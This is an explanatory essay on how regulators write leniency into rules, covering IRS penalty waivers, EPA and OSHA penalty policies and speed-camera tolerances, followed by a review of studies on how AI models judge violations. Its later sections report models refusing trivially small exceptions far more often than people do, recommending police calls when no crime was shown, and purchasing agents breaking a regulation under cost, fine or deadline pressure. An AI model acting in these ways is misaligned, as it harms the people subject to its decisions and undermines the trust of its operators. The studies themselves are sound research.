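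The IRS's First Time Abate waiver doesn't depend on why the taxpayer lapsed. According to The Tax Adviser in 2013, taxpayers qualified if they had filed all required returns, had paid or arranged to pay what they owed, and had received no penalty of a "significant" amount in the previous three years. The IRS already has almost all of this in its records, but it defined "significant" only in a redacted passage of its manual. Many employees avoided judging what was significant by searching the account for any penalty code at all, so the only criterion that called for judgement became a yes-or-no check even though nobody had rewritten it.

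### The Reasonable Cause Assistant

The IRS requires staff to decide many of these requests with a program called the Reasonable Cause Assistant (RCA). It is a decision tree that leads the user through fixed questions and does not learn from past cases. *Interim Guidance on Penalty Relief Advocacy, and Using the Reasonable Cause Assistant* (Olson, 2012) explains to the Advocate's staff how it works. The employee picks a category that fits the taxpayer's explanation, such as illness or destroyed records, then answers the program's questions and enters the relevant dates. The program recommends removing the penalty, keeping it, or suspending the case until the taxpayer sends more evidence. Other possible results are to remove one penalty and keep another, or to classify the dispute as not being about reasonable cause.

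Before it considers any excuse, the Reasonable Cause Assistant (RCA) checks whether the taxpayer's record qualifies them for First Time Abate. That waiver accounted for 82% of the penalties that staff removed using the program in fiscal 2009, so most of those removals depended on the taxpayer's record rather than an excuse.

Employees can override a wrong conclusion if they explain why, and Olson gave an example of when they should. A taxpayer filed late, and the program correctly found no reasonable cause. It also denied First Time Abate, correctly applying a clear rule to an account that wrongly showed penalties from two years earlier. Those penalties belonged to someone else, who had filed a return under the taxpayer's Social Security number.

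Taxpayer Advocate Service (2010) had already warned Congress that such automation "can substitute for judgment and discretion, to the taxpayer's detriment". Two years later the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which audits the IRS, examined a sample of abatements that staff had decided with the RCA. The Tax Adviser reports that 89% of them were incorrect and that employees had corrected none of the errors. A 2011 report by the IRS's advisory council put the error rate at 55% of all abatement requests. The two figures differ too much for either to be treated as precise.

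The program was not solely to blame, because its conclusion depends on the category and answers the employee enters, and The Tax Adviser notes that many employees did not know how to use it. GAO's *Tax Administration* (1990) found that the IRS had correctly granted 91% of abatements, but that figure is not directly comparable with these because it covers only relief the IRS granted and leaves out everyone the agency wrongly refused.

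Applying a waiver with fixed criteria went badly, even though it should be easy for software. The IRS does much better at calculating penalties. Replying to a recommendation in Taxpayer Advocate Service's *Civil Penalty Administration*, it reported that its reviews find about 98% of penalties correctly computed. The Advocate objected that this figure doesn't account for penalties the IRS later removes. A penalty can be correctly computed at 5% a month of the right sum even if the taxpayer should never have had to pay it.

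### Relief for those who knew to ask

The larger failure, unrelated to the program, was that many eligible taxpayers did not get the First Time Abate waiver, which the IRS granted only on request and did little to publicise. TIGTA's *Penalty Abatement Procedures Should Be Applied Consistently to All Taxpayers* (2012) estimated that this affected about 250,000 people with late-filing penalties and 1.2 million with late-payment penalties for tax year 2010. The penalties came to more than $181 million, or roughly $125 each. In TIGTA's *Taxpayers Who Qualified for Penalty Relief Did Not Receive It* (2012), the inspector general, J. Russell George, objected to waivers that went only to people who knew how the IRS works.

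The IRS's abatement was already a written rule, with the same criteria for everyone. In practice it favoured people who had an accountant or were willing to wait on the phone. More than 90% of the individuals who qualified for tax year 2010 did not receive it, according to The Tax Adviser. If a regulator trained an assistant on the IRS's old abatement files, the assistant might well learn to recommend leniency more often for people with professional advisers.

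TIGTA recommended telling taxpayers about the waiver and granting it only after they had paid the tax they currently owed, so that it would work as an incentive. In 2010, Olson had proposed the simpler remedy of applying the waiver automatically. The IRS later estimated that this would produce an extra 1.35 million waivers, worth $261 million, and free 99 to 167 employees for other work.

### The Automatic Exemption from Penalty

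The IRS adopted that remedy on July 8, 2026. Its new Automatic Exemption from Penalty applies to taxpayers who filed on time and paid any tax due in each of the three previous years or, for quarterly returns, in twelve consecutive quarters (IRS, 2026). The IRS does not charge these taxpayers the penalty for filing, paying or depositing tax late, and it sends them a notice explaining why. They still owe the tax and interest. Frank Bisignano, the IRS's chief executive, said people should not have to formally request relief "that is routinely granted".

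The exemption is narrow. IRS's *Automatic Exemption from Penalty* (2026) excludes penalties for inaccurate returns and for late information returns, which report things like payments to other people. Estate and gift tax returns generally do not qualify, because people file them too rarely to build up a three-year record. The IRS is phasing in the exemption, starting with 2025 returns, and it will fully replace First Time Abate for eligible returns due from January 2027.

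*A Long-Awaited Taxpayer Win* (Taxpayer Advocate Service, 2026) reports that nearly 220,000 taxpayers received First Time Abate in fiscal 2025. The National Taxpayer Advocate estimates that more than 1.5 million, about seven times as many, would have received relief under the new system. The implied shortfall of about 1.3 million is fairly believable because it is close to TIGTA's estimate from 2012 and to the IRS's own.

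The exemption's effect on punctuality is less certain. The Tax Adviser raised the concern in 2013 that automatic waivers could weaken penalties, because people learn what will happen next time by asking for relief and receiving a letter about it. The new notices should still teach some of this. But the IRS has given up the leverage that TIGTA wanted it to use, because once it grants the exemption for a tax year, it is not supposed to charge the covered penalties later, even if the taxpayer never finishes paying.

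An agency can also forgive penalties it should have kept. In an audit planned for fiscal 2015, TIGTA reviewed 100 cases in which the IRS had removed penalties for inaccurate returns and found that the IRS had not always made sure the removal was appropriate. TIGTA's recommendations covered the large-scale projects in which the IRS removes penalties to correct accounts it had wrongly charged. Taxpayers have no reason to report a mistake in their favour, so the agency has to look for these errors itself.

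### A waiver that uses up a right

The Advocate mainly objects to the order in which the IRS applies the two kinds of relief. The IRS applies the automatic exemption first, even if the taxpayer has an excellent excuse, and the taxpayer then cannot get it again for three years.

Suppose an emergency operation causes a taxpayer with a clean record to file and pay two months late, with $4,000 owing. The IRS automatically waives the penalties of about $400. Two years later the same person forgets the deadline and is again two months late with $4,000 owing. Forgetting is not reasonable cause, and the first waiver used up the exemption, so this time the taxpayer pays the penalties of about $400.

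If the IRS had considered the operation first, the statute would have excused the first lapse. The exemption would still have been available for the second, and the taxpayer would have paid nothing in either year. The facts and both rules are the same, but the order in which the IRS applies the rules costs the taxpayer $400.

TIGTA identified this problem in 2012, so the IRS had fourteen years' notice. Under the request system, a well-advised taxpayer could sometimes avoid it. The Tax Adviser told accountants to argue reasonable cause first and save the waiver for later, and Olson instructed the Advocate's staff to explain the trade-off and let the taxpayer choose. The automatic system helps more than a million people who would never have requested relief, but it removes that choice for a smaller number who would have made a well-advised request.

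The IRS argues that reasonable cause depends on each taxpayer's facts and circumstances, so a computer cannot assess it when a return arrives. That seems right, but the Advocate doesn't need the computer to assess it, because the IRS could let taxpayers substitute reasonable cause for the exemption afterwards. The Advocate reports that IRS leaders agreed in writing to an approach that would have preserved reasonable-cause relief, and then changed course. The IRS was concerned about the extra staff that approach would need.

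Examining excuses might add little work if the IRS waited, because only people who slip twice within the period need their first excuse examined. Olson once proposed letting them prove it at that point, but also called this arrangement a "Rube Goldberg contraption", meaning an absurdly complicated machine. People would have to hunt for hospital records from two years before. The Advocate has also suggested adding a box to the return for anyone with an excuse to declare, and the IRS is considering it. This would let the IRS collect the evidence while it is fresh. It would also fit the rule against fettering, which requires officials to stay willing to consider exceptions.

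### Grids, discounts and confessions

Environmental and labour regulators have written down other kinds of leniency. EPA's *RCRA Civil Penalty Policy* (2003), which covers hazardous waste, uses a penalty matrix. Staff rate both the violation's potential for harm and the firm's departure from the requirement as major, moderate or minor. Together, the ratings determine which of nine cells applies, and each cell gives a range of dollar amounts. In 2003, the mildest cell ran from $110 to $549 and the harshest from $22,000 to $27,500, and EPA has since raised the amounts for inflation. Staff then choose a figure within the range and adjust it for factors such as good faith, past violations and the money the firm saved by not complying.

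Software can instantly look up a cell in a matrix, but someone has to choose the ratings. A missing label on a drum of mildly dirty rinse water has little potential for harm, while the same omission on a drum of cyanide solution could kill a firefighter. Officials using a matrix still have to judge the potential for harm, but they must state their judgement, so a supervisor can disagree with it.

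EPA has automated more of its response to firms that report themselves. Under its audit policy, if a firm discovers its own violation, discloses it within 21 days and corrects it promptly, EPA can waive most or all of the part of the penalty that reflects seriousness. Since 2015 firms have made these disclosures through an online system called eDisclosure. For certain paperwork violations of the law on reporting stored chemicals, a firm that certifies it has met every condition automatically receives a notice closing the matter without a penalty. The notice is valid only if the firm's statements are true. For most other violations, the system just acknowledges the disclosure, and EPA decides whether the firm qualifies if the agency later considers enforcement. The plating shop's late hazardous-waste report would be in this second group.

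EPA and the IRS both let a computer forgive routine paperwork lapses when the conditions are easy to state, and leave the rest to a person. For evidence, the IRS relies on its own records of when people filed and paid, whereas EPA relies on the firm's own statements, backed by the threat of withdrawing the relief.

OSHA's penalty reductions vary in how much judgement they need. Anyone with an accurate headcount can apply the reduction for small employers, whereas the "Quick-Fix" credit needs proof of the repair. OSHA's manual has also allowed a reduction for good faith, which depends on an inspector's opinion of the employer's safety programme.

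With headcounts, the problem is that one extra worker can sharply raise what a firm pays. The discount falls from 70% to 30% at the 26th worker, so a firm pays $4,000 more on a $10,000 penalty. An inspector would not think that one extra worker made the firm that much more blameworthy. Regulators can soften such jumps with a sliding scale, but that makes the rule harder to explain.

### When everyone knows the tolerance

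Speed camera enforcement has followed written rules for leniency for decades. Police guidance in England and Wales suggests enforcing at 10% plus 2 miles an hour above the limit, which means 35 in a 30 zone. In New York City, state law allows a camera ticket only when a driver exceeds the limit by more than ten miles an hour. These margins exist partly because speedometers and cameras are imperfect, but ten miles an hour is well beyond any measuring error and is better understood as leniency.

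Once drivers know that a limit of 30 isn't enforced below 35, some will treat 35 as the limit. The legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen described the general problem in *Decision Rules and Conduct Rules* (1984). A legal system gives the public rules about how to behave and gives officials rules about how to respond, and the two can usefully differ as long as the public doesn't learn the officials' rules.

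A regulator could keep its tolerances secret, as the IRS did with its definition of "significant". The agency also withheld the largest penalty that staff could waive over the phone, saying that disclosure might impair tax administration. But accountants who call the IRS every week learn roughly where the ceiling is, which gives their clients an advantage over other taxpayers. Secrecy also prevents the outside scrutiny that Kenneth Culp Davis wanted for lenient decisions. Publishing an exemption like the IRS's probably does little damage, because a taxpayer who exploits it once has to comply perfectly for years before using it again. Publishing a camera tolerance would probably do more, because drivers could use it on every journey.

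### Fifty-two versions of one speed limit

Someone still has to translate a policy written in English into code. In *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* (2013), Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog and two colleagues tested how much that step matters by having 52 programmers write software to issue speeding tickets for one car's journey. The task looked unusually easy because a sensor had recorded the car's speed and the programmers knew the limits along the route. Speeding is also a strict-liability offence, as a post on the Oxford Uehiro Centre blog points out, so the software did not have to consider why the driver was speeding.

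Working separately, the programmers produced totals that ranged from no tickets to one for every reading above the limit. Part of the spread came from their instructions, since some had to follow the letter of the law and others its intent. In Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013), the researchers explain that programmers also had to decide whether each reading was a separate offence or whether a continuous run of them was one. The law left this open, and a police officer with a speed gun doesn't have to decide it. If a sensor takes a reading every second and a car spends five minutes over the limit, the first approach gives 300 tickets and the second gives one, though both arguably enforce the law as written.

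A third group of programmers received a detailed, legally reviewed design specification. Their results varied less, though they still did not all agree. This is encouraging for regulators because it suggests that much of the disagreement comes from questions a lawyer can settle beforehand. The programmers had no legal training, and a real agency would test its software before using it.

Laws written for machines to apply can also be ambiguous. *When logic lays down the law* (2018) examines a road-transport regulation meant for automatic enforcement and finds ambiguities in its text. It proposes writing such laws with the precision of formal logic. That could settle how to count a lorry driver's minutes at the wheel, but it would help much less with a standard like "ordinary care".

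### Which kinds of leniency survive

In 1988, a task force on tax penalties proposed that the IRS administer them in a responsive, reasonable and reproducible way. Taxpayer Advocate Service's *Civil Penalty Administration* (2024) quotes its definitions. Responsive administration means hearing the taxpayer's case and giving it proper weight. Reasonable administration means applying written rules in light of their purpose, and reproducible administration means reaching the same result on the same facts, whichever office decides. Writing leniency down makes it more reproducible but usually less responsive.

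Little is lost by writing leniency as a rule when it never depended on a person's explanation of what happened. A reward for a clean record works almost as well when applied automatically, and may even work better, because it reaches people who would not have known to ask. Discounts for small firms and margins for slightly exceeding a limit can also be written as rules, though they create sharp cutoffs and people adjust their behavior to them. Leniency in return for a repair can be written as a rule as long as someone confirms the repair.

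Leniency based on a person's circumstances mostly cannot be written as a rule and applied automatically. An agency can list the common excuses, as the RCA does, but an employee still has to decide whether the taxpayer's illness was bad enough, and the list cannot include excuses nobody has thought of. An inspector's informal bargain with a manager who is plainly trying to comply mostly cannot become a rule either, because managers would learn to seem cooperative if the regulator promised in writing to overlook small breaches whenever they did.

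Software could apply a written waiver to the plating shop's late report using the filing dates, tell the shop what it had done, and let the shop claim a better excuse without losing the waiver. A written rule could also excuse a missing drum label that someone replaces during the visit, but applying it would require an inspector on site, or a very good photograph, to establish what was in the drum and whether the new label is correct.

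## Do AI models judge violations as people do?

Suppose an AI model assesses the plating shop's drum from the inspector's photographs. It could get the facts wrong, such as by reporting that a label is missing when it is on the far side of the drum. It could misread the rule and demand a label on a drum of clean water, which the rule doesn't cover. Or it could get both right but propose an unsuitable response, such as the maximum fine for a missing label that an employee replaced on the spot.

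A model might lean towards severity or leniency in any of these ways before the regulator has given it a policy. Researchers have tested for this by giving models and people the same cases. The people were mostly members of the public or lawyers, and none were inspectors.

### Describing a skirt and accusing its wearer

In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) found that the way developers collect training data makes models lean towards severity. They invented four simple codes: a dress code, a policy for school meals, a rule about dogs in apartment buildings, and guidelines for comments in an online forum. Each code prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in a meal.

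One group of online workers marked whether each of three features was present in a picture or comment, without seeing the rule. The researchers counted the item as a violation if a worker marked any of the features. A second group read the rule, decided whether the item broke it, and then picked the features that justified their answer. For each rule, each group made 20 judgements on each of 2,000 items.

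In all four settings, labels from the workers who only marked features implied more violations, although the two methods should logically agree. The gap was less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. It was usually largest for borderline items. About 63% of the meals on which the feature-markers disagreed with each other received significantly different verdicts from the two groups.

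Checklists can create some of this gap because each feature is another chance for error. A worker who wrongly marks each of three features 5% of the time will wrongly mark at least one about 14% of the time. That can't be the whole explanation, because workers who knew the rule were also less likely to report 11 of the 12 individual features. Telling the workers who marked features what the assessment was for, such as whether a dog would suit a small indoor space, did little to narrow the gap.

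Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give others the benefit of the doubt when an answer amounts to an accusation. Wrongly calling a skirt a violation may harm the person wearing it, while wrongly calling it short is only an inaccurate description.

The researchers then trained image and text classifiers on each set of labels and tested them against the verdicts of people who knew the rule. Classifiers trained on the feature labels were less accurate and more often misclassified acceptable items as violations. Accuracy fell about as much as it would from adding errors to 20–40% of the training labels or discarding at least half of the data.

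A regulator could easily repeat this mistake. The cheap way to build a tool that recognises open waste containers is to pay people to mark whether each lid is clamped. But the rule requires containers to be "closed", and inspectors asked to judge that would probably excuse some borderline lids that the tool would flag. Balagopalan and colleagues recommend collecting judgements about whether the rule was broken, under conditions that limit bias, and testing any model on them before using it. Past enforcement decisions are judgements of this kind, but they reflect the gaps and prejudices of the inspectors who made them.

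Feature labels may still be good enough for an assistant that only reports to an inspector, as long as it sticks to describing those features. An inspector who reads "the lid is not clamped" can still give the benefit of the doubt, which the word "violation" would remove. The experiment also suggests that some leniency enters when people decide whether a doubtful case is a breach at all. This complicates the idea that officials first establish a breach and then decide whether to be lenient.

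### Ratings against legal experts

Large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text, can assess a case without labels from the regulator. *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) tested ten of these models on the European Union's AI Act. The researchers generated 120 extracts of technical documentation for fictional AI systems, such as credit-scoring and exam-monitoring tools, and designed two-thirds of them to break a particular article of the Act. Three people with legal training, from a team of six, rated each extract from 1 (very low probability of compliance) to 5 (very high). The models then rated the same extracts.

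Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came within one point of the experts' median rating on 113 of the 120 extracts. On average, five models were harsher than the experts and five were more lenient.

| Model | Average difference from experts (negative is harsher) | Average size of error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −0.23 | 0.46 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.15 | 0.60 |
| GPT-5 | −0.07 | 0.45 |
| Grok 4 | +0.24 | 0.48 |
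| GPT-4o | +0.46 | 0.56 |
| o3 mini | +0.74 | 0.78 |

OpenAI's o3 mini was the most lenient, rating 54% of the extracts above the experts' median and fewer than 2% below it. A regulator that used it to screen documents would miss breaches that a lawyer would probably notice.

The experts also disagreed with one another. One had a harsh bias of about 0.9 points and another a lenient bias of 0.6, a wider gap than between any two of the models. One extract about credit scoring received ratings of 1, 5 and 5. Matching the median of such a group is a reasonable target, but it doesn't show that a model has read the law correctly.

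Marino and colleagues also tried telling GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to be "harsh" and "critical". This reduced its lenient bias, but its ratings matched the experts' less well by every other measure. So an instruction can make a model stricter on average without helping it identify which cases deserve strictness.

Models do best when a rule has a definite answer. In an April 2026 lecture reported in University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the legal scholar Eric Posner described an example, a test in which judges and AI models had to decide which state's law governed a dispute. The judges were inconsistent and sometimes made mistakes, while the models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, applied the rules without error. The comparison is a little unfair to the judges, because the researchers counted every departure from the law as an error even though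 some of the legal tests gave judges latitude.

Disputed wording is harder for models. *Not ready for the bench* (2025) found their interpretations of legal language unstable and out of step with people's. One such dispute is whether a container is "closed" when its lid rests on the rim. Comparing a filing date with a deadline is much closer to the task that the models performed perfectly.

### One dollar over the limit

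Even a model that reads the rule correctly may apply it where most people would not. In *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions*, DosSantos DiSorbo, Ju and Aral (2025) asked 303 Americans and thirteen language models whether to make exceptions to ten everyday policies. They varied how far each case exceeded the policy's limit.

In one scenario, a welfare counsellor could issue food stamps immediately only to families with a monthly income of $150 or less, and other families might wait up to 45 days. When a family earned $151, 79% of participants approved immediate help. In another scenario, a friend had asked for flour costing no more than $10, and 92% of participants would buy it at $10.01. The models usually refused in both kinds of case, and often refused a trivial excess as firmly as a large one. People, by contrast, became stricter as the excess grew. About 60% would deliver a pizza 0.01 miles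 outside the delivery area, but only 9% would deliver one 15 miles outside it.

The ten policies and six levels of excess made 60 combinations. People refused significantly less often than OpenAI's models in all 60, and less often than Google's Gemini models, the most flexible group, in 48.

DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues then tried to make the models more flexible. Telling them to reason with an ethical theory mostly changed the reasons they gave for refusing. When told to consider consequences, GPT-4o still refused to buy the flour because the friend might be upset about the extra cent. Asking a smaller model to reason in steps only reduced the average gap between its refusal rates and people's from 45 percentage points to 41.

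Fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on examples, worked much better. Some models learned only from people's yes-or-no answers, and others also learned from the short explanations people gave.

| Average gap from people's refusal rates, in percentage points | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 42.6 | 37.4 |
| Trained on yes-or-no answers | 29.3 | 16.2 |
| Trained on answers with explanations | 15.9 | 21.9 |
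| Trained with explanations, tested on other scenarios | 23.6 | 15.8 |

The paper's abstract calls explanations critical, but its results support this only for GPT-4o, which learned more from 50 answers with explanations than from 303 without. Gemini did slightly better without explanations. The GPT-4o comparison is rough, because OpenAI's system rejected many of the training sets and the two kinds of training covered slightly different scenarios. The improvement on unfamiliar scenarios is more impressive. The models' refusals also came to depend more on how serious the exception was, so the models had not simply learned to say yes.

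None of the scenarios specified whether the person deciding had authority to make an exception, which makes the results harder for a regulator to apply. A counsellor who approves the family earning $151 may be acting kindly but unlawfully, so refusing may be right, or at least defensible. The experiment also doesn't test how a model behaves when the law expressly allows leniency. The participants were laypeople with nothing at stake, and DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues acknowledge that professionals might keep closer to policy.

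An agency could train a model the same way on its own inspectors' decisions and reasons. The model would still be mirroring the inspectors, with the risks that brings, but a supervisor could at least read the reasons before the model learned from them. An explanation such as "the label was back on before I left" is easier to approve than a bare record of no action.

### A sympathetic defendant

*Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025) tested GPT-4o on a case with more at stake than the pizza customer's, an appeal in an international war crimes case. It repeated an experiment that other researchers had run on 31 US federal judges, varying whether the defendant was described sympathetically and whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent. Sympathy influenced the judges. GPT-4o followed precedent whether or not the defendant was described sympathetically, as law students had done in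 the same experiment, and none of the changes the researchers made to its instructions led it to behave like the judges.

Posner treated this formalism as a possible weakness in his lecture, asking the audience whether they would want law students to be judges. In enforcement, whether it is a weakness depends on what the model ignores. A likeable owner should not get a smaller fine than a rude one, so a model that ignored charm would improve on many inspectors. But a clean record and a prompt repair also make an owner sympathetic, and most enforcement policies count them as good reasons for leniency. Posner and Saran's experiment can't show whether GPT-4o would ignore charm but still take these reasons into account.

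Instructions made much more difference in a larger set of experiments. Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople, lawyers and judges across six experiments and about 50,000 decisions. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law and disregarded the legal rules when told to decide according to justice, whereas people balanced the two under either instruction. Requiring reasons or supplying precedents had little effect on the models, but they became somewhat less rigid when asked to consider sympathy or to predict what a judge would do.

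This suggests that a model's strictness depends partly on how the question is worded. An assistant told to "apply the labelling rule" might ignore the immediate correction, and one told to "treat the shop fairly" might ignore the firefighters the rule protects. Katz and Zamir also found that the models' answers varied much less than people's. A regulator would welcome that consistency if the instruction were right, but a badly worded instruction would produce the same mistake in every case.

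Sympathy may also sway models. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) tested five models, including two versions of ChatGPT 5, for the "virtuous victim" effect, the tendency to think better of people because someone has wronged them. The effect was larger in the models than in people. The models were somewhat less susceptible than people to the halo effect, in which one good quality colours the whole judgement, and much less influenced by prestigious credentials. Nobody has tested whether these results carry over to inspection, but if they do, a model might ignore an owner's reputation yet be swayed by an account of an injured worker.

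### Recommending action without a crime

So far the models have mostly been too strict in applying a rule they were given. Jain, Calacci and Wilson (2024), in *As an AI Language Model, "Yes I Would Recommend Calling the Police"*, found that models can also be severe without finding any breach. They gave language models material from home surveillance videos and asked whether a crime had occurred and whether to call the police, and the two answers often didn't match. Gemini and Claude recommended calling the police for around 40% of the videos that showed no crime, and models were more likely to recommend it in neighbourhoods with mostly minority residents.

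Jain and colleagues did not ask people the same questions. They thought residents were unlikely to call the police so often over nothing. That is plausible, though a person might reasonably report someone trying car doors before any theft. The mismatch between finding and recommendation is still worrying for enforcement. An inspector who reads "no breach found, recommend follow-up visit" needs to know what the recommendation is based on. If the software gives no reason, the recommendation may be based partly on the neighbourhood.

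Models can also agree on the facts and the calculation and still give opposite advice. Vanderbilt Law School describes an experiment in which models advised someone on whether to break a contract that had become unprofitable to honour. Every model correctly calculated that breaking it began to pay at about $2,001. GPT-5 recommended breaking it every time, Gemini Pro 71% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.1 only 4% of the time. Breaking a contract is different from breaking a safety rule, since the law usually lets a party pay damages instead of performing. But if an agency replaced one supplier's model with another's, its enforcement advice could change in the same way, even if its policy stayed the same.

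### The price of an uncertified toner cartridge

Whether a model obeys rules is also evidence of its attitude to them. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, tested twelve models as purchasing assistants at a fictional company. Each model had to choose a supplier of toner cartridges and was told to keep costs down. An environmental regulation called for suppliers with a particular certificate. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800.

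When the prompt included a regulation that "requires" certified suppliers and mentioned no fine, ten of the twelve models complied every time, including Gemini 3 Flash. But Gemini's compliance fell to 34% when the prompt added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, and returned to 100% when the prompt described a large fine and a likely audit. Economists have seen people respond to small fines in a similar way. When some daycare centres began fining parents for late pickups, more parents came late, apparently because they now saw lateness as something they could buy.

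The models also responded to social signals. With a small fine and a neutrally worded rule, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast complied 8% of the time, but 92% of the time when it learned that another company had been caught and fined. A manager's permission to choose any supplier eliminated compliance in 15 of the 48 combinations of model and penalty. An urgent deadline was more damaging, reducing every model's compliance to 9% or less under the neutral wording and a small fine. Adding an instruction to follow all laws regardless of what the user asked restored full compliance in only one model, Qwen 3.5 Flash, and three others still chose an uncertified supplier every time.

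Okamoto and colleagues emphasise that overall compliance ranged from 43.5% to 89.5% depending on the model. That range overstates how often the models broke the law, because it includes trials in which the prompt said that certification was "not mandatory", so choosing the cheaper supplier broke no rule. It also includes trials with the neutral wording, which announced the regulation without commanding anything. The trials that used "requires" are better evidence of lawbreaking. In those trials, the small fine had little or no effect on most of the models but caused large drops in compliance in three.

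These models seem to behave in the opposite way to the ones that refused to spend an extra cent on flour. The prompts may explain most of the difference. In the flour scenario, the only explicit instruction was the price limit, whereas the purchasing assistant was also told to save money and sometimes had to satisfy a manager or meet a deadline. Katz and Zamir's results fit this explanation, since their models also favoured whichever consideration the instructions emphasised.

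Okamoto and colleagues tested whether models follow a rule, not how they judge someone else's breach of it. Still, an inspector's assistant will often be given the penalty schedule, a supervisor's targets and a filing deadline, and a regulator would be unwise to assume that these affect only how fast it works. In the study, the model left the regulation it was overriding out of its stated reasoning in only 4% of the violations.

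### Where the errors are

Several of these results come from models that developers have since replaced. Balagopalan and colleagues used small image and text classifiers. Nobody appears to have repeated their comparison, or the tests on food stamps, the sympathetic war crimes defendant and the police calls, with a 2026 language model. The AIReg-Bench ratings cover models up to GPT-5 and Grok 4. The choice-of-law test included Gemini 3 Pro, so the main finding to hold up on newer models is that they apply clear legal rules consistently. The purchasing experiment also used more recent models, though many were small or freely downloadable.

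Newer tests mostly measure whether models understand rules. *NormWorlds-CF* (2026) builds artificial worlds of facts, rules and priorities in which a program can calculate the right answer, so researchers can see exactly what improves when a model gets better. *NormGym* (2026) tests whether seven AI agents can work out 50 norms by interacting, comparing each agent's description of a norm with the real one at 200 points during the interaction. Both would help to detect a misread rule, but a model could do well on either and still recommend far too large a fine.

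On present evidence, models differ most clearly from people in how they think a violation should be handled. In the flour and food stamp scenarios, the facts were fixed and the policy was simple, yet models refused exceptions that most people would make. The contract experiment shows the difference even more clearly, because the models had agreed on everything except the advice. Some models erred towards severity by advising harsh action when there was no crime, while others gave up a legal requirement in order to meet a deadline.

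Misreading rules is less of a problem when the wording is precise, but it remains one when the wording is vague. There is least evidence on how often models misread facts, mainly because researchers usually gave them a written description of what had happened. Balagopalan and colleagues did use photographs, but they studied how training labels change a classifier's verdict on doubtful features, not whether a modern model can identify what is in a picture. To assess the plating shop's drum, an assistant would have to interpret the photograph, apply the labelling rule and weigh the immediate correction. None of these experiments tested all three together, so they can't show how often an assistant that misread the photograph would still give the inspector a confident recommendation.

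## If the official decides, does human judgement survive the AI's advice?

An assistant that misreads the photograph of the drum does little harm if the inspector catches the mistake. She stood next to the drum and can go back to look again. Deferring to the official protects the shop only if the official can, and sometimes does, reach a different answer from the one the software points towards.

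### The case for leaving it to the inspector

Legislatures usually give an official the power to decide whether to enforce, and some bar software from exercising discretion at all. Even where the law doesn't address the question, there are good reasons to leave decisions about leniency to a person.

An official can listen to the people affected. Fresno found out about pool-filling only when households phoned. The owner of the plating shop might explain that the drum arrived unlabelled that morning, or that the employee who files the reports was in hospital. Software can record such an explanation, but somebody has to decide whether to believe it and how much it should count.

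An official can also answer for the choice. A supervisor can ask an inspector why she excused one shop and fined its competitor. The supervisor can then retrain her, overrule her or, if she took a bribe, report her to the police. If software makes the choice, the supervisor has to question its designers, who probably know nothing about either shop.

An inspector who misjudges drum labels does so in her own district, where a colleague may notice, while a badly worded instruction to an AI assistant could produce the same misjudgement across the whole country. Officials also know things that are never recorded in the files, as Gujarat's pollution board seemed to.

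Deferring also requires less of the regulator, which doesn't have to write down what its leniency is for before it starts, or trust that its old case files are fair.

### From grant officers to system designers

An official can formally have discretion but lose it in practice. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) traces how this happened at two large Dutch agencies.

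The officials who awarded student grants once knew most of their applicants and decided almost everything themselves. They estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts. They might give a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. The head of the department sometimes saw a student arrive by car and concluded that anyone with a car could pay for a degree.

The agency began using computers in the mid-1960s, at first to store information and print the officers' decisions. Automating each step forced the agency to formalise the step before it. Printing decisions required standard types of decision, which required a standard assessment, which required standard information about each student. By the early 1980s the computer proposed each decision and the officer could accept or reject it. Officers were still formally responsible, but in practice "they merely pressed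 a button". A 1986 law then set out the assessment in detail, and staff who typed in forms replaced the officers.

Traffic enforcement changed faster. Before 1990, a Dutch police officer who stopped a speeding driver could just give a warning, a prosecutor could drop the case, and a judge could consider the circumstances. Then cameras and a central collection agency took over the ordinary cases, with a fixed fine for each level of speeding. At first the agency didn't print its telephone number on the notices. A driver who could show that a road sign was missing might once have got a reduction, but the new law no longer allowed one.

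Bovens and Zouridis argue that discretion moved to the people who design the systems. Designers and their legal colleagues decide how to define vague terms and which databases to connect. At the student grants agency, a court later rejected the way they had turned the rules on travel expenses into an algorithm. A designer's misreading affects every student, rather than one at a time as a grant officer's prejudice did. It was also unclear who the designers answered to.

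Bovens and Zouridis did not see all this as a loss, because an expert system can't be swayed by seeing who came by car. They also limited their argument to "decision-making factories", agencies that process thousands of similar cases under detailed law. Tax penalties fit that description well, but hazardous-waste inspection fits it less well because someone still has to visit the shop.

The worry about deferring to officials is that they end up where the grants agency was in the early 1980s, when a responsible official had a button to press. An assistant can bring an inspector to that stage without making any decisions, through what it shows, ranks and omits. It could truthfully summarise the plating shop as "two violations, including unlabelled hazardous waste", or as "clean record, report two days late, label replaced during visit". An inspector who reads only the first line of each case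 may well respond differently to the two summaries. If the shop is last on a list of 200, she may never open the file. And if the assistant has already drafted a penalty notice, she can agree in seconds but has to start a new letter to disagree.

### Manure on the snow in Wisconsin

A trial in Wisconsin provides unusually good evidence of how officials use AI findings that leave the legal question to them. Rothbacher, Rodolfa and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Environmental Protection*, tested software that searches satellite images of farmland for manure. Manure spread on frozen or snowy ground can wash into streams and wells, so Wisconsin generally bans farms with at least 1,000 "animal units" from spreading liquid manure in February and March, or solid manure on frozen or snow-covered fields. Smaller farms don't face the same ban.

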